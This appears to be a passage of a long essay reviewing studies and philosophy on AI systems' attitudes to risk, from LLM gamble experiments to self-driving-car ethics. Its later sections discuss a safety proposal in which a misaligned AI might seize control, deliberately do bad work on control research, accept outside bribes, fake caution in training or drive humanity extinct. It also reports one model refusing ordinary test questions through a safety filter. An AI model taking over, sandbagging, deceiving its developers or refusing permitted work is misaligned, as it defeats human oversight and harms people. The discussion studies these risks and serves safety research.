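At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 was indifferent between roughly $7.6 million for certain and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the four cautious models were not cautious because they miscalculated it.

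Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the models' caution grew. The models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training text, since people also become more cautious as real stakes rise. The later training that makes models safe and helpful may instead have made them more cautious when the consequences are serious. For this second explanation, Mikaelson and colleagues cite work on models' risk preferences by Shumiao Ouyang, Hayong Yun and Xingjian Zheng, first released in 2024.

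A third possibility is that the models value each extra dollar less than the one before. A person with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of her total wealth would have a premium for these gambles of almost nothing at $10 and about 13% at $10 million. She has no pure risk aversion, yet her results would look much like those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini.

To see whether it matters who benefits, the researchers told the models to choose for themselves, for a human or for another AI system. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate what that person or system would prefer. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who benefited. The table shows those five models' certainty equivalents for the 20-token gamble, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

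| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The differences among Llama's results could come entirely from how it handled the tie at 10 tokens. The shifts in Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are too large to come from the tie alone. They look like Buchak's principle of extra caution on behalf of strangers, but the instructions suggest a simpler explanation. The models had to guess a person's preferences, and most people are somewhat risk-averse about money, so a certainty equivalent of 8 may just be a sensible guess. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol did the task badly, because it treated an unknown person as perfectly risk-neutral.

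Even the cautious models were not very cautious. If Kimi K3 weighed lives as it weighed a person's tokens, it would value the 50% chance of saving three people at 1.16 lives and send the team to Accident 2. To prefer Accident 1, a model would need a certainty equivalent below 6.67 tokens. But a model's choice in one gamble is a poor guide to its choices in others. In a plain choice between dollar amounts, GLM-5.2 accepted about $65 instead of an even chance of $400 or nothing, which shows far more caution than preferring Accident 1 would require.

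Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that the tokens would have further consequences, such as giving an AI system extra computing power or determining how strongly researchers would steer its future answers towards helpfulness. For a human, each token was worth $10. Eighteen of the twenty changes that passed their statistical test were towards caution. Opus 5's choices shifted by about one token when the tokens determined its own steering, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not shift at all. Nobody knows whether the models treated any of these consequences as real.

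### Stories around the same gamble

The researchers then put the gambles into thirteen short scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about an AI system's own position. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were cautious in the scenario about a teachers' pension fund.

Some of this caution reflects what a model values rather than its attitude to risk. In one scenario, an AI system can make a fixed share of its decisions without human review, or take a gamble with an even chance of making 80% or 10% of them without review, an average of 45%. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14%. It explained that oversight catches its mistakes and that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. A risk-neutral chooser with those views would also take the 14%. Gemini, offered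 a fixed 34%, treated independence as something to maximise and took the gamble.

The medical scenario has the opposite problem. A policymaker can recommend a drug that gives patients 8.5 more years on average, or one that gives half of them 15 years and the other half 2. With many patients, individual outcomes average out, as they did in the hundred rescues, so the total is nearly the same under both drugs. A policymaker would therefore have reason to avoid the second drug only if they were cautious about each patient's prospects rather than the total. The scenario doesn't specify which kind of caution the model should have.

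The pension answers show that a model's stated reasons may be weak evidence of its attitude to risk. Opus 5 twice chose between a fund that guaranteed 5% a year for a decade and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year over the same period. It once took the guarantee, arguing that a suitably cautious investor should reject the gamble. The other time it took the gamble, arguing that even a far more cautious investor should accept it. The first argument is correct for money invested for ten years, but the second applies its formula to a single year's return.

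A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every call in which it had to choose tokens for itself and 69% of those in which it chose for a human. The refusals came with a code from a safety filter. In the scenario about independent decisions, the refusal rate was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the certain option first. These refusals provide no evidence about how the model weighs chances, although Mikaelson and colleagues at one point describe them as more extreme risk aversion. They rightly left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis.

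### Calculating, and acting on the result

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models look steady because they calculate expected values and choose the larger one. That calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. If so, it explains both the models' risk neutrality and their steadiness, and neither need come from anything like a temperament.

On the 20-token gamble, older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the payments together or could write out their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate.

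The second piece of evidence comes from the models' written reasoning in the scenarios and in a token game with monetary stakes. The researchers collected 13,538 answers that picked the option with the lower expected value, and had two other language models classify the reasons without being shown which model had written each answer. Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of these answers for any model outside the GLM family, where the figure reached 11%. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value, usually correctly, and then chose against it because of the story. Newer models did this less often. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

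These findings seem to conflict because they come from different conditions. The first suggests that older models had trouble calculating, and the second that they calculated perfectly well. A model that must answer at once has no space to work through the arithmetic, while one that can write at length can do so and can also reconsider its choice about the pension.

In an independent study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximises the expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people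 tend not to maximise the expected payoff.

Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open model, and the version trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved more like the maximiser. This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison across companies, although the reasoning versions may also write more before they answer. When a list of past results replaced the stated probabilities, all the leading models behaved less like the maximiser, and the conversational ones changed most. One would expect this if risk neutrality depends on having an easy sum to do.

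But showing models the expected value isn't enough to make them risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster printed the expected return of every investment, and all twelve models they tested were still risk-averse. The test with rising stakes also gave four leading models the expected value, and they still grew more cautious as the stakes rose. Models seem to be more cautious with money and investments than with abstract tokens.

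Models can also be steady without following expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote some scenarios in which a low result triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models avoided the gamble in these scenarios, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their answers. The researchers suggest that a model is steady whenever a scenario leaves it only one defensible rule, whichever rule that is. This hypothesis is the best available account of the trend, but it rests partly on the models' written reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may not reveal what produced their choices.

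### What even odds leave out

Every gamble in these tests of Mikaelson and colleagues has a 50% chance of each result. In terms of Buchak's theory, they measure the risk function r at a single point. Consider a machine with this function:

r(p) = √p ÷ [√p + √(1 − p)]

The machine gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.5. If it values each extra unit equally, it will look risk-neutral in all these tests, and it will send the team to Accident 2. On the road, however, it gives the pedestrian's 0.3% chance of death a weight of 5.2%, and the two passengers' 0.1% chance a weight of 3.1%. Staying in lane then scores −0.052 and changing lanes −0.061, so the car stays, whereas a risk-neutral car would change lanes. The tests can't distinguish this machine from one that maximises expected value, and the two differ most over the rare disasters that matter for safety.

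Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and the difficulty of separating risk aversion from the tendency to value each extra unit less than the last. They also warn that a model's answers about hypothetical lotteries may not predict what it does when it can act. None of their scenarios offers a choice between saving one life for certain and a chance of saving several, so they don't show which rescue any current model would choose.

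### Perceived danger and action

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, avoided printed lotteries. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks in which the chooser first has to judge how dangerous the situation is:

- **Drone.** The chooser steers a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden sideways wind. It rates the danger after the flight. Caution means spending more moves on correcting the course and fewer on getting ahead.
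- **Triage.** The chooser watches a simulated patient's changing vital signs, rates the risk and assigns one of five levels of urgency. More urgent counts as more cautious.
- **Investment.** The chooser studies the price history of three assets, rates the market's risk and divides up a portfolio. A larger share in the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

Someone may act cautiously because she sees more danger or because she responds more cautiously to the danger she sees. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and task relating the danger rating to the decision, which was scored from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude and its slope to measure how sharply decisions change as perceived danger rises.

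Most models were consistent within a task. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time on average. Grok 4 managed only 80.3%. Across tasks, the slopes showed no stable order, but the heights nearly did:

| Task | Most cautious | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
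| Triage | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |
| Investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

Of the six models, Grok 4 took the most risk as a pilot and the least as a doctor and as an investor. The other five ranked in the same order of risk-taking on every task.

### What five models can show

Sun and colleagues measure the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and 0 when they show no agreement. Without Grok 4, W is 1.00, with a p-value of 0.017. With all six models, the published ranks give a W of about 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard.

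The agreement among the five remaining models is unlikely to be an accident, although leaving out the one model that doesn't fit, after seeing the results, is normally a bad sign. If each task had put the six models in a random order, the chance that removing any one of them would leave the other five in perfect agreement is at most 1 in 2,400. The exclusion does limit how useful the finding is. A hospital that predicted how each model would triage patients from how it flew a drone would have been right about five models and completely wrong about the sixth, with no sure way of knowing beforehand which one that was. Grok 4's erratic decisions within tasks might have served as a warning, but one case is too little evidence for a general rule.

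The order of the models might also be stable because they use the rating scale differently. The method compares decisions at the same danger rating, and each model supplies its own ratings. Suppose two models judge a patient to be in equal danger and assign the same urgency, but one rates that danger 40 and the other 70. The second will look bolder, because it assigns the same urgency at 70 as the first does at 40. If it uses high numbers everywhere, it will look bolder in every task. In the drone task, a model also rates the danger after seeing how its own flight went, so a high rating may partly reflect collisions caused by its own reckless flying. Giving all the models the same danger rating and asking only for a decision would help to rule out these explanations.

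Sun and colleagues also report that the models occupy a narrower range of attitudes than people do. They show this in a graph without a statistical test, and six models would usually span a narrower range than a hundred people even if attitudes varied as much among models as among people. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people drawn at random cover on average about half the range of a hundred. The models may still be unusually alike. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on many people's feedback averages out their differences, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

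### Neutral on paper, cautious in practice

Mikaelson and colleagues found models converging on risk neutrality, while Sun and colleagues found them keeping distinct attitudes from task to task. These results are compatible. Sun and colleagues rank models against one another, and a ranking can stay the same when all the models shift together. Mikaelson and colleagues measure how far each model is from neutral. They also found a loose consistency, in that no model was clearly risk-averse in some of their scenarios and clearly risk-seeking in others.

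The tasks also differ in whether the expected value can be calculated. A 50% chance of 20 tokens is worth 10 tokens on average, but a drone pilot in an unknown wind or a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no such figure to work from. A habit of maximising expected value gives little guidance in those cases, so other tendencies can show more clearly. The studies also tested different models. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, while Mikaelson and colleagues used mostly their successors. Nobody has yet given both sets of tests to the same models, which would show whether a model that is risk-neutral when given the odds keeps its place in the ranking when it has to judge the danger itself.

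The second kind of task is more realistic for a rescue centre. Thoma's coordinator knows that the chance of saving the three people is 50%, but a real coordinator has to estimate it from a bad phone line and the crew's guess. A model might send the team to Accident 2 whenever somebody supplies the percentage, and to Accident 1 when it has to estimate the chance from the call.

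## Which attitude to risk a machine should be given

If a rescue centre's caution depended on whether somebody supplied the percentage, nobody would have chosen its attitude to risk. The obvious attitude for designers to choose deliberately is that of whoever the machine acts for. Thoma treats machines such as self-driving cars as moral proxies, or extensions of the agency of some person or group, because nobody can sensibly blame the machines themselves. But a car might be a proxy for its owner, for the company that designed it or for the public. She uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whose proxy it should be.

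### Users or designers

Thoma groups the candidates by how many choices they control. Low-level agents are those who would face a single choice themselves if there were no machine, such as a driver or the local authority that runs a rescue service. High-level agents, such as designers and regulators, can decide how large numbers of machines will choose.

There are reasons to hope that it makes no difference whether a machine represents its owner or a regulator. If owners could adjust their cars' ethical settings, each might pick a selfish one, although all of them would prefer everybody's car to be more altruistic. Owners would then have their own reasons to accept a compulsory setting, probably the one a good regulator would pick. And if one car's choice has no effect on another's, it is natural to think that the right choice is the same whoever makes it.

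Thoma argues that both hopes fail because of attitudes to risk. On the dual carriageway, what happens to one car doesn't depend on how the others are programmed, so a compulsory setting gives a cautious owner no benefit from coordination and replaces the choice she would have made with one she rejects. Staying in lane is a reasonable response to an emergency she will probably never meet, but if a regulator adopts it as a policy for 100,000 such emergencies, it will almost certainly kill more people. So a proxy for users must sometimes be risk-averse in single choices, while a proxy for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in them.

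A machine that acts for users could get its attitude to risk from a setting that each owner controls, or from a survey of what people would do. If the designers knew nothing about the owners, they could fall back on Buchak's principle of being as cautious as is reasonable on behalf of strangers. Most designers instead build machines that maximise the expected value of a performance measure, which makes sense if the machines are proxies for high-level agents. Thoma points out that designers who use this standard method are therefore taking a side in the dispute, although few of them seem to have noticed.

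### What each answer costs

One argument for following users' attitudes to risk comes from liberal neutrality, the idea that powerful institutions should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and a company can stay neutral by letting each owner decide for her own machine. Another argument is that if the owner will be held responsible for what her car does, it seems unfair to give her a car whose choices make sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cars.

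Some writers add that compulsory settings are paternalistic. Thoma replies that overriding a person's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make. Her reply also weakens the argument from neutrality. Someone who picks a bold setting for her own savings bears the risk herself. But in the lane case the owner is safe whatever the car does, and the people who might die are a pedestrian and two passengers who had no say in her settings. Behind a veil of ignorance, all three would want cars to change lanes. It is hard to see why neutrality should protect the owner's attitude to risk rather than the safety of these three people.

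Following owners' attitudes to risk would also lead to more deaths. If half of owners chose to stay in lane, 100,000 of these emergencies would kill 250 people on average, compared with 200 if every car changed lanes. A regulator who thought the choice belonged to the owners would have to accept the extra deaths. Thoma says that, as far as she knows, nobody who favours leaving the choice to owners has acknowledged that more people would die.

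The main argument for the high-level answer is that designers settle many choices at once. To build cautious cars on their customers' behalf, they would have to ignore consequences they can foresee. Thoma also takes an argument about luck from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Whether a car ever meets a dangerous emergency, and whether anyone is hurt when it does, is partly luck. Blaming only the unlucky owners seems unfair if everyone else used the same car in the same way. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all the users responsible as a group, and Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness.

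This answer also has drawbacks. A risk-neutral rescue centre will often save nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, and many people will still think it chose wrongly after careful thought. A few companies and governments will also make decisions that drivers and local officials used to make. That is a loss even if the companies choose well, and every copy of a program will share their mistakes.

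### Why sharing responsibility does not settle it

Thoma thinks that treating a machine as everybody's proxy can't guide its design, even if, as many believe, designers, users and others share responsibility for what it does. The car has to either stay in its lane or change lanes. Before its designers and owners can negotiate which it should do, they have to agree on whether they are discussing one emergency or 100,000.

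She also thinks the conflict makes it harder to share responsibility fairly. If designers build cautious cars for the owners' sake, they will have to answer for a death toll they could have reduced. If they build risk-neutral cars, owners will have to answer for choices they would never have made. Anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the problem framed from her own position, but these claims can't all be met.

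This may slightly overstate the difficulty. Citizens can share responsibility for a law that some of them voted against, so choosing the frame by a fair procedure might make it fairer to share responsibility afterwards, though somebody would still have to choose the frame first.

The blame can fall on whoever had the least control. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian at night in March 2018. The employee supervising the car says she was checking work messages as instructed and believed an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, though the head of their agency also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the employee, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Clatterbuck and colleagues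 warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by asking users to approve a machine's plans at the last second. A user's approval means little without the time and information to refuse.

### Representatives and tools

The right attitude to risk depends on the machine, so Clatterbuck and colleagues separate programs that represent a user from off-the-shelf tools. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in a user's name should take the risks she would take, since other people will treat its decisions as hers. If she uses a program only to get a result, its developers can give it whatever attitude works best.

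The distinction is related to why people value caution. A user whose program gambles and wins has lost something only if she values safety for its own sake, and the same is true of the unconscious patient whose doctor takes a chance that pays off. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that valuing caution for its own sake favours representatives that copy the user, while treating it as a means to an end leaves more room for tools.

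Their model for a good tool is an investment company's menu of funds. The broker Charles Schwab published figures for how three model portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one would have grown by 8.1% a year, with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one by 10% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A customer can choose between them without knowing much about finance, but she can't choose a portfolio made up entirely of shares, because the experts who drew up the menu left it out.

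Many arrangements fall between copying a user's attitude to risk exactly and giving everyone the same machine. A program could copy the user's attitude unless it was unreasonable, or start risk-neutral and move only slightly towards her attitude. Developers could also set the attitude themselves but vary it by task, so that a program was more careful with large investments than with restaurant bookings.

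By this test, the rescue centre is a tool. Nobody calling for help needs it to reflect the temperament of the official in charge. The self-driving car is a mixed case. An owner might reasonably expect it to share her attitude to the risk of arriving late, but she has a much weaker claim to decide how it treats risks to other people's lives.

### What developers owe

If developers control a machine's attitude to risk, even partly, they share responsibility for the harm it does. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare developers to drivers. A driver who knows her brakes are bad and drives anyway is reckless, and one who never has them checked is negligent. To avoid negligence, developers should test how a program behaves under different attitudes to risk before they release it. They should also publish the results in a form users can understand. For a travel assistant, that might mean reporting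 how many flights its users miss and how long they wait at airports.

Avoiding recklessness may require limits on what users can choose. An investment assistant with an extreme taste for risk might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, and a developer probably shouldn't offer such a product even to a willing customer. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't say where the limit should be, because it depends on the stakes and on the kind of decision.

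A cautious user's attitude to risk can also endanger other people. Suppose a passenger hates being late, and her car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Driving that fast would reduce her risk of being late but endanger everyone else. An instruction to be risk-averse must therefore specify which outcomes the machine should be cautious about.

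The developers' own attitudes to risk also matter, because any default they choose is a gamble if they don't know how cautious a user is. Clatterbuck and colleagues, like Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, doubt that taking too much risk is always a worse mistake than taking too little, so a cautious default partly reflects the developers' own caution.

### Finding out how cautious a user is

A program that copies its user's attitude to risk needs evidence of that attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three kinds, each suited to a different way of training the program. It can imitate what the user has done in the past, follow her description of herself, or learn from her choices between options it gives her. Economists who study risk usually take the last approach, asking people to choose between lotteries.

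Clatterbuck and colleagues think choices between lotteries are the weakest evidence of a person's attitude to risk. The degree of risk aversion that researchers infer from these choices changes with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the setting, so a program that learned from them would pick up incidental features of the questions. The same person may also buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which a simple utility curve can't easily explain. Since no theory of risk fits everybody, Clatterbuck and colleagues would not design a program to assume that any one theory is true of its user.

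Citing work by Dohmen and colleagues, Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's track records and general self-descriptions are better evidence of their attitudes to risk than their choices in imaginary lotteries. One likely reason is that a person who describes herself as fairly cautious is summing up many situations, while a lottery choice reflects the details of one. Such descriptions are coarse, so Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using them to sort people into broad types, which a program could then refine. After a bad result, for example, the program could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether she still wanted it to take such risks.

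Knowing a person's broad attitude to risk is enough to choose among three portfolios for them, but not to decide whether their car should change lanes. The risk functions p² and 1 − √(1 − p) both describe cautious people, but the car would change lanes under the first and stay in its lane under the second. Past choices won't help either, because hardly anyone has chosen between a chance of one death and a smaller chance of two. So even those who think the car should copy its owner in an emergency would have little evidence of what the owner would choose.

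### Caution as a safeguard

All these proposals assume that the machine will do what its developers intended. AI safety researchers worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals nobody meant to give them. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should prepare for this by training systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power.

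Their example is a system that ends up wanting only to make paperclips. If it pursues this goal openly, its developers will retrain it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control of the world. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money on paperclips. But if the system is risk-neutral about resources and has a 50% chance of seizing control, it will cooperate only for more than half of what it would gain by succeeding. Nobody could safely pay that much, and the system would have no reason to believe a promise to do so.

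A small payment can be enough if each extra dollar is worth less to the system than the one before. Thornley and MacAskill illustrate this with the following utility function, where x is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

They give the example of a choice between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The $70 option and the calculated scores in the table are new, and show how the function works for a system that starts with nothing.

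| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | 0.32 |
| $40 for certain | 0.33 |
| 50% chance of any sum, however large | at most 0.50 |
| $70 for certain | just over 0.50 |

The system prefers a certain $40 to a gamble worth $50 on average. More importantly, its utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of any prize scores at most 0.5. It would therefore choose a certain $70 over a 50% chance of owning the universe.

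Thornley and MacAskill calculate that even if the system puts its chance of being paid at only 51%, it will prefer an offer of about $394 to a 50% chance of a successful rebellion. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day. They recommend paying much more, partly to allow for error and partly because such systems may matter morally.

The system maximises expected utility and is cautious only because each further dollar adds less utility than the last, so its caution is not pure risk aversion. The coffee drinker who can't tolerate a second cup is cautious for the same reason. Thornley and MacAskill prefer this approach to theories like Buchak's because it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Like the coordinator for whom each further life added half as much utility as the one before, a system that rejects a gamble once will also reject a long series of them, and it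 doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

The function is the same exponential utility that worked so badly for the rescue centre. It makes a machine indifferent to very large prizes, which is terrible when its job is to rescue people but useful if it might try to take over the world.

Developers would not have to set the degree of caution exactly. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the system would be almost risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, and an offer of $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling at the same odds. But too much caution could make the system prefer a small theft it would probably get away with to a larger but less certain reward. Suppose it could either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With the original function it would cooperate, but a system about seven times as risk-averse would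 steal the $10.

### Whether a cautious machine would be useful

Thornley and MacAskill argue that a risk-averse system could still do ambitious work, because it would be cautious about its own resources but its employer could pay it to take risks with other things. Similarly, most hedge fund traders are cautious about their own money, so funds design bonuses that encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with clients' money.

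The authorities can do the same at the rescue centre. Suppose the centre's program has the utility function above and cares only about its pay, and they pay it $10.54 for saving one person and $35.67 for saving three. These sums have utilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so the program is risk-neutral about lives and sends the team to Accident 2. A different pay scale would make it choose Accident 1. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal concerns what a system wants for itself and leaves open how cautious it should be on behalf of the people it serves, so it is compatible with the other answers.

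Thornley and MacAskill also argue that the system need not stop trying once it has a few hundred dollars, even though another dollar would add almost nothing to its utility. In their view, utilities describe only which gambles a system prefers, not how hard it will work. Rich people make less effort for an extra dollar because they dislike effort, and developers may be able to avoid training that dislike into a machine.

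They think payment could make even a misaligned system more useful. Such a system might deliberately do bad work on tasks that would make rebellion harder, such as AI control research. If doing a task properly would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the cautious one would require $1.99. When nobody can yet judge the work, developers could check samples of it or promise to pay once they can. With a five-year delay and the same 51% trust, they would have to promise about $633.

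### Rival offers and the fear of catastrophe

If a few hundred dollars can buy a system's cooperation, a criminal or a hostile government might buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a cautious system's choice depends more on an offer's credibility than on its size. If the system estimates a 51% chance that its developers will pay and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will, it will take the developers' $394 over the outsider's offer of the entire universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible because developers can build a record of keeping their promises and any outside offer might be a test.

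This reply depends on the developers' reputation for keeping their promises. If the system thought an outsider's promise of $400 had a 60% chance of being kept, it would score that offer at 0.59 and the developers' at only 0.50. Because of the safeguard, an outsider could then corrupt the system for little money.

The same reliance on trust limits what the proposal can do about very powerful systems. If a system puts its chance of being paid at 90%, no payment will keep it from a rebellion that it expects to succeed 95% of the time. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect weaker systems to come first, and those could be paid to help make later ones safe. A bolder system might rebel too early and fail, which would give people a clear warning, but it would try only if it had some chance of success, so the attempt would be dangerous. A cautious system could provide a warning more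 safely, by accepting a modest sum and spending it on what it really wants.

Caution may also conflict with the system's other goals. The utility function levels off as outcomes improve, but falls more and more steeply as they get worse. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a system that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and applies the function to the number of blue paperclips minus red ones. It would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent worse fates, much as risk aversion favoured extinction in Pettigrew's model.

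Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment helps here too, because the system could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. If it expects to be paid and to be able to spend the money in at least half of the cases where a catastrophe happens, it will obey even an instruction that doubles the risk. But some instructions might multiply a very small risk by 1,000, and it would obey those only if it was more than 99.9% sure of being paid in a catastrophe. They therefore advise against combining this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with a system that aims to follow instructions within fixed rules.

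### Pretending to be cautious

The most serious objection is that a system might only pretend to be cautious. Suppose that during training it already wants vast resources and understands that its developers will change it if it gambles. It will choose the certain $40 every time and wait for a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill concede that developers would then be in trouble.

They argue, however, that training is less likely to miss caution than most of what developers aim for. A system trained to follow instructions could learn countless other goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. A system trained to be cautious can learn almost any goal and still be safe to deal with, as long as it values extra resources less the more it has. Nobody can safely test directly whether caution learned with small sums would hold when the system could gain control of the world.

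A machine may also learn caution quickly. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. If training can instil caution that quickly, a system might become cautious before it understands its situation well enough to pretend to be. Thornley and MacAskill admit this is speculation, since nobody can yet predict the order in which a system will acquire its goals and abilities.

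## Whether a machine can have a risk strategy of its own

If 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously, the caution could belong to the model, which made the choices, or to the researchers, who picked the examples. Calling a machine's attitude to risk "its own" can mean several things, and many humans would not meet the most demanding standard.

| What "its own" could mean | How to test it |
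|---|---|
| The machine chooses differently from its user | Give both the same gambles |
| Its attitude to risk is distinct from its values and probability estimates | Measure those separately and see whether they already explain its choices |
| The attitude persists | Change the wording, the stakes and the subject |
| The attitude is not just copied from human text or guessed from the user | Change what the machine hears about other people, or ask about things people rarely face |
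| The machine holds the attitude for reasons | Offer it good and bad grounds for changing its mind |

The tests get harder further down the table, but a machine can pass a later one and fail an earlier one. A machine doesn't have to differ from its user to have its own attitude to risk, since a woman who weighs chances exactly as her husband does may still have her own.

The weakest test requires only that a machine choose differently from its user. Passing it isn't worth much, because the difference can come from a fault, such as a bad sensor in a car. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which language models judged the risk preferences of hundreds of fictional people from their profiles. In simple tasks, the models sorted people into risk-seeking and risk-averse much as earlier research would predict. In complex tasks, they gave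 similar and often unreasonable answers for everyone. Those answers can't have matched every person's attitude, so the models pass the test, but only because they did the job badly.

### Separating the attitude from the values

A machine programmed with the risk function r(p) = p² passes the second test easily, because its values and its risk function are separate parts of the program. The caution that *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends fails the test, because it consists in valuing each additional dollar less and so belongs to the system's values.

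For a language model, someone first has to find out what it values without using gambles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to do this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time, in both orders, and asked which it preferred. They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit how often the model preferred one event to another:

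Probability of preferring x to y = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a model prefers x 84% of the time, the two averages differ by one unit of the combined spread.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choice would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't merely repeat their training text.

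Coherence of this kind is compatible with different attitudes to risk. Both rescue coordinators prefer saving three people to saving one, and one to none, yet they send the team to different accidents. A more relevant test is whether the utility a model gives to a gamble equals the expected utility of the gamble's outcomes. Suppose a model's answers put saving nobody at 0, saving one person at 1 and saving three at 3. If it values a 50% chance of saving three at 1.5, it is neutral about risk relative to its own values. If it values that chance at 0.75, it is cautious in a way that its values don't explain. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities larger models give to gambles are closer to the expected utility, which suggests that these models have little pure risk aversion.

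The weak point of the scale is that it treats how reliably a model picks one event over another as a measure of how much better it thinks the event is. But someone may choose £101 over £100 every time without thinking it much better. Buchanan and Foster also found that the strength of a model's preference could change when an option merely moved to another place in the menu. Mikaelson and colleagues say that in their later benchmark they have not tried to separate models' attitudes to risk from their utility curves. So it remains uncertain whether any current language model passes this test.

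### Cautious about $100, then offered the universe

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on persistence, reported in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be risk-averse about prizes of up to $100, and then offered it prizes so large that they had to explain what the money could buy. In one instruction, they told the model to treat $10⁷⁰ as buying 10⁶⁰ times what $10 billion buys today. In each question, the model chose between a safe option called "Cooperate", which offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and "Rebel", which offered a worse chance of a vastly larger one.

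The target was the exponential utility function from the safety proposal, with its setting of 0.01 per dollar. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of instilling it:

| Method | What it does | Chose "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
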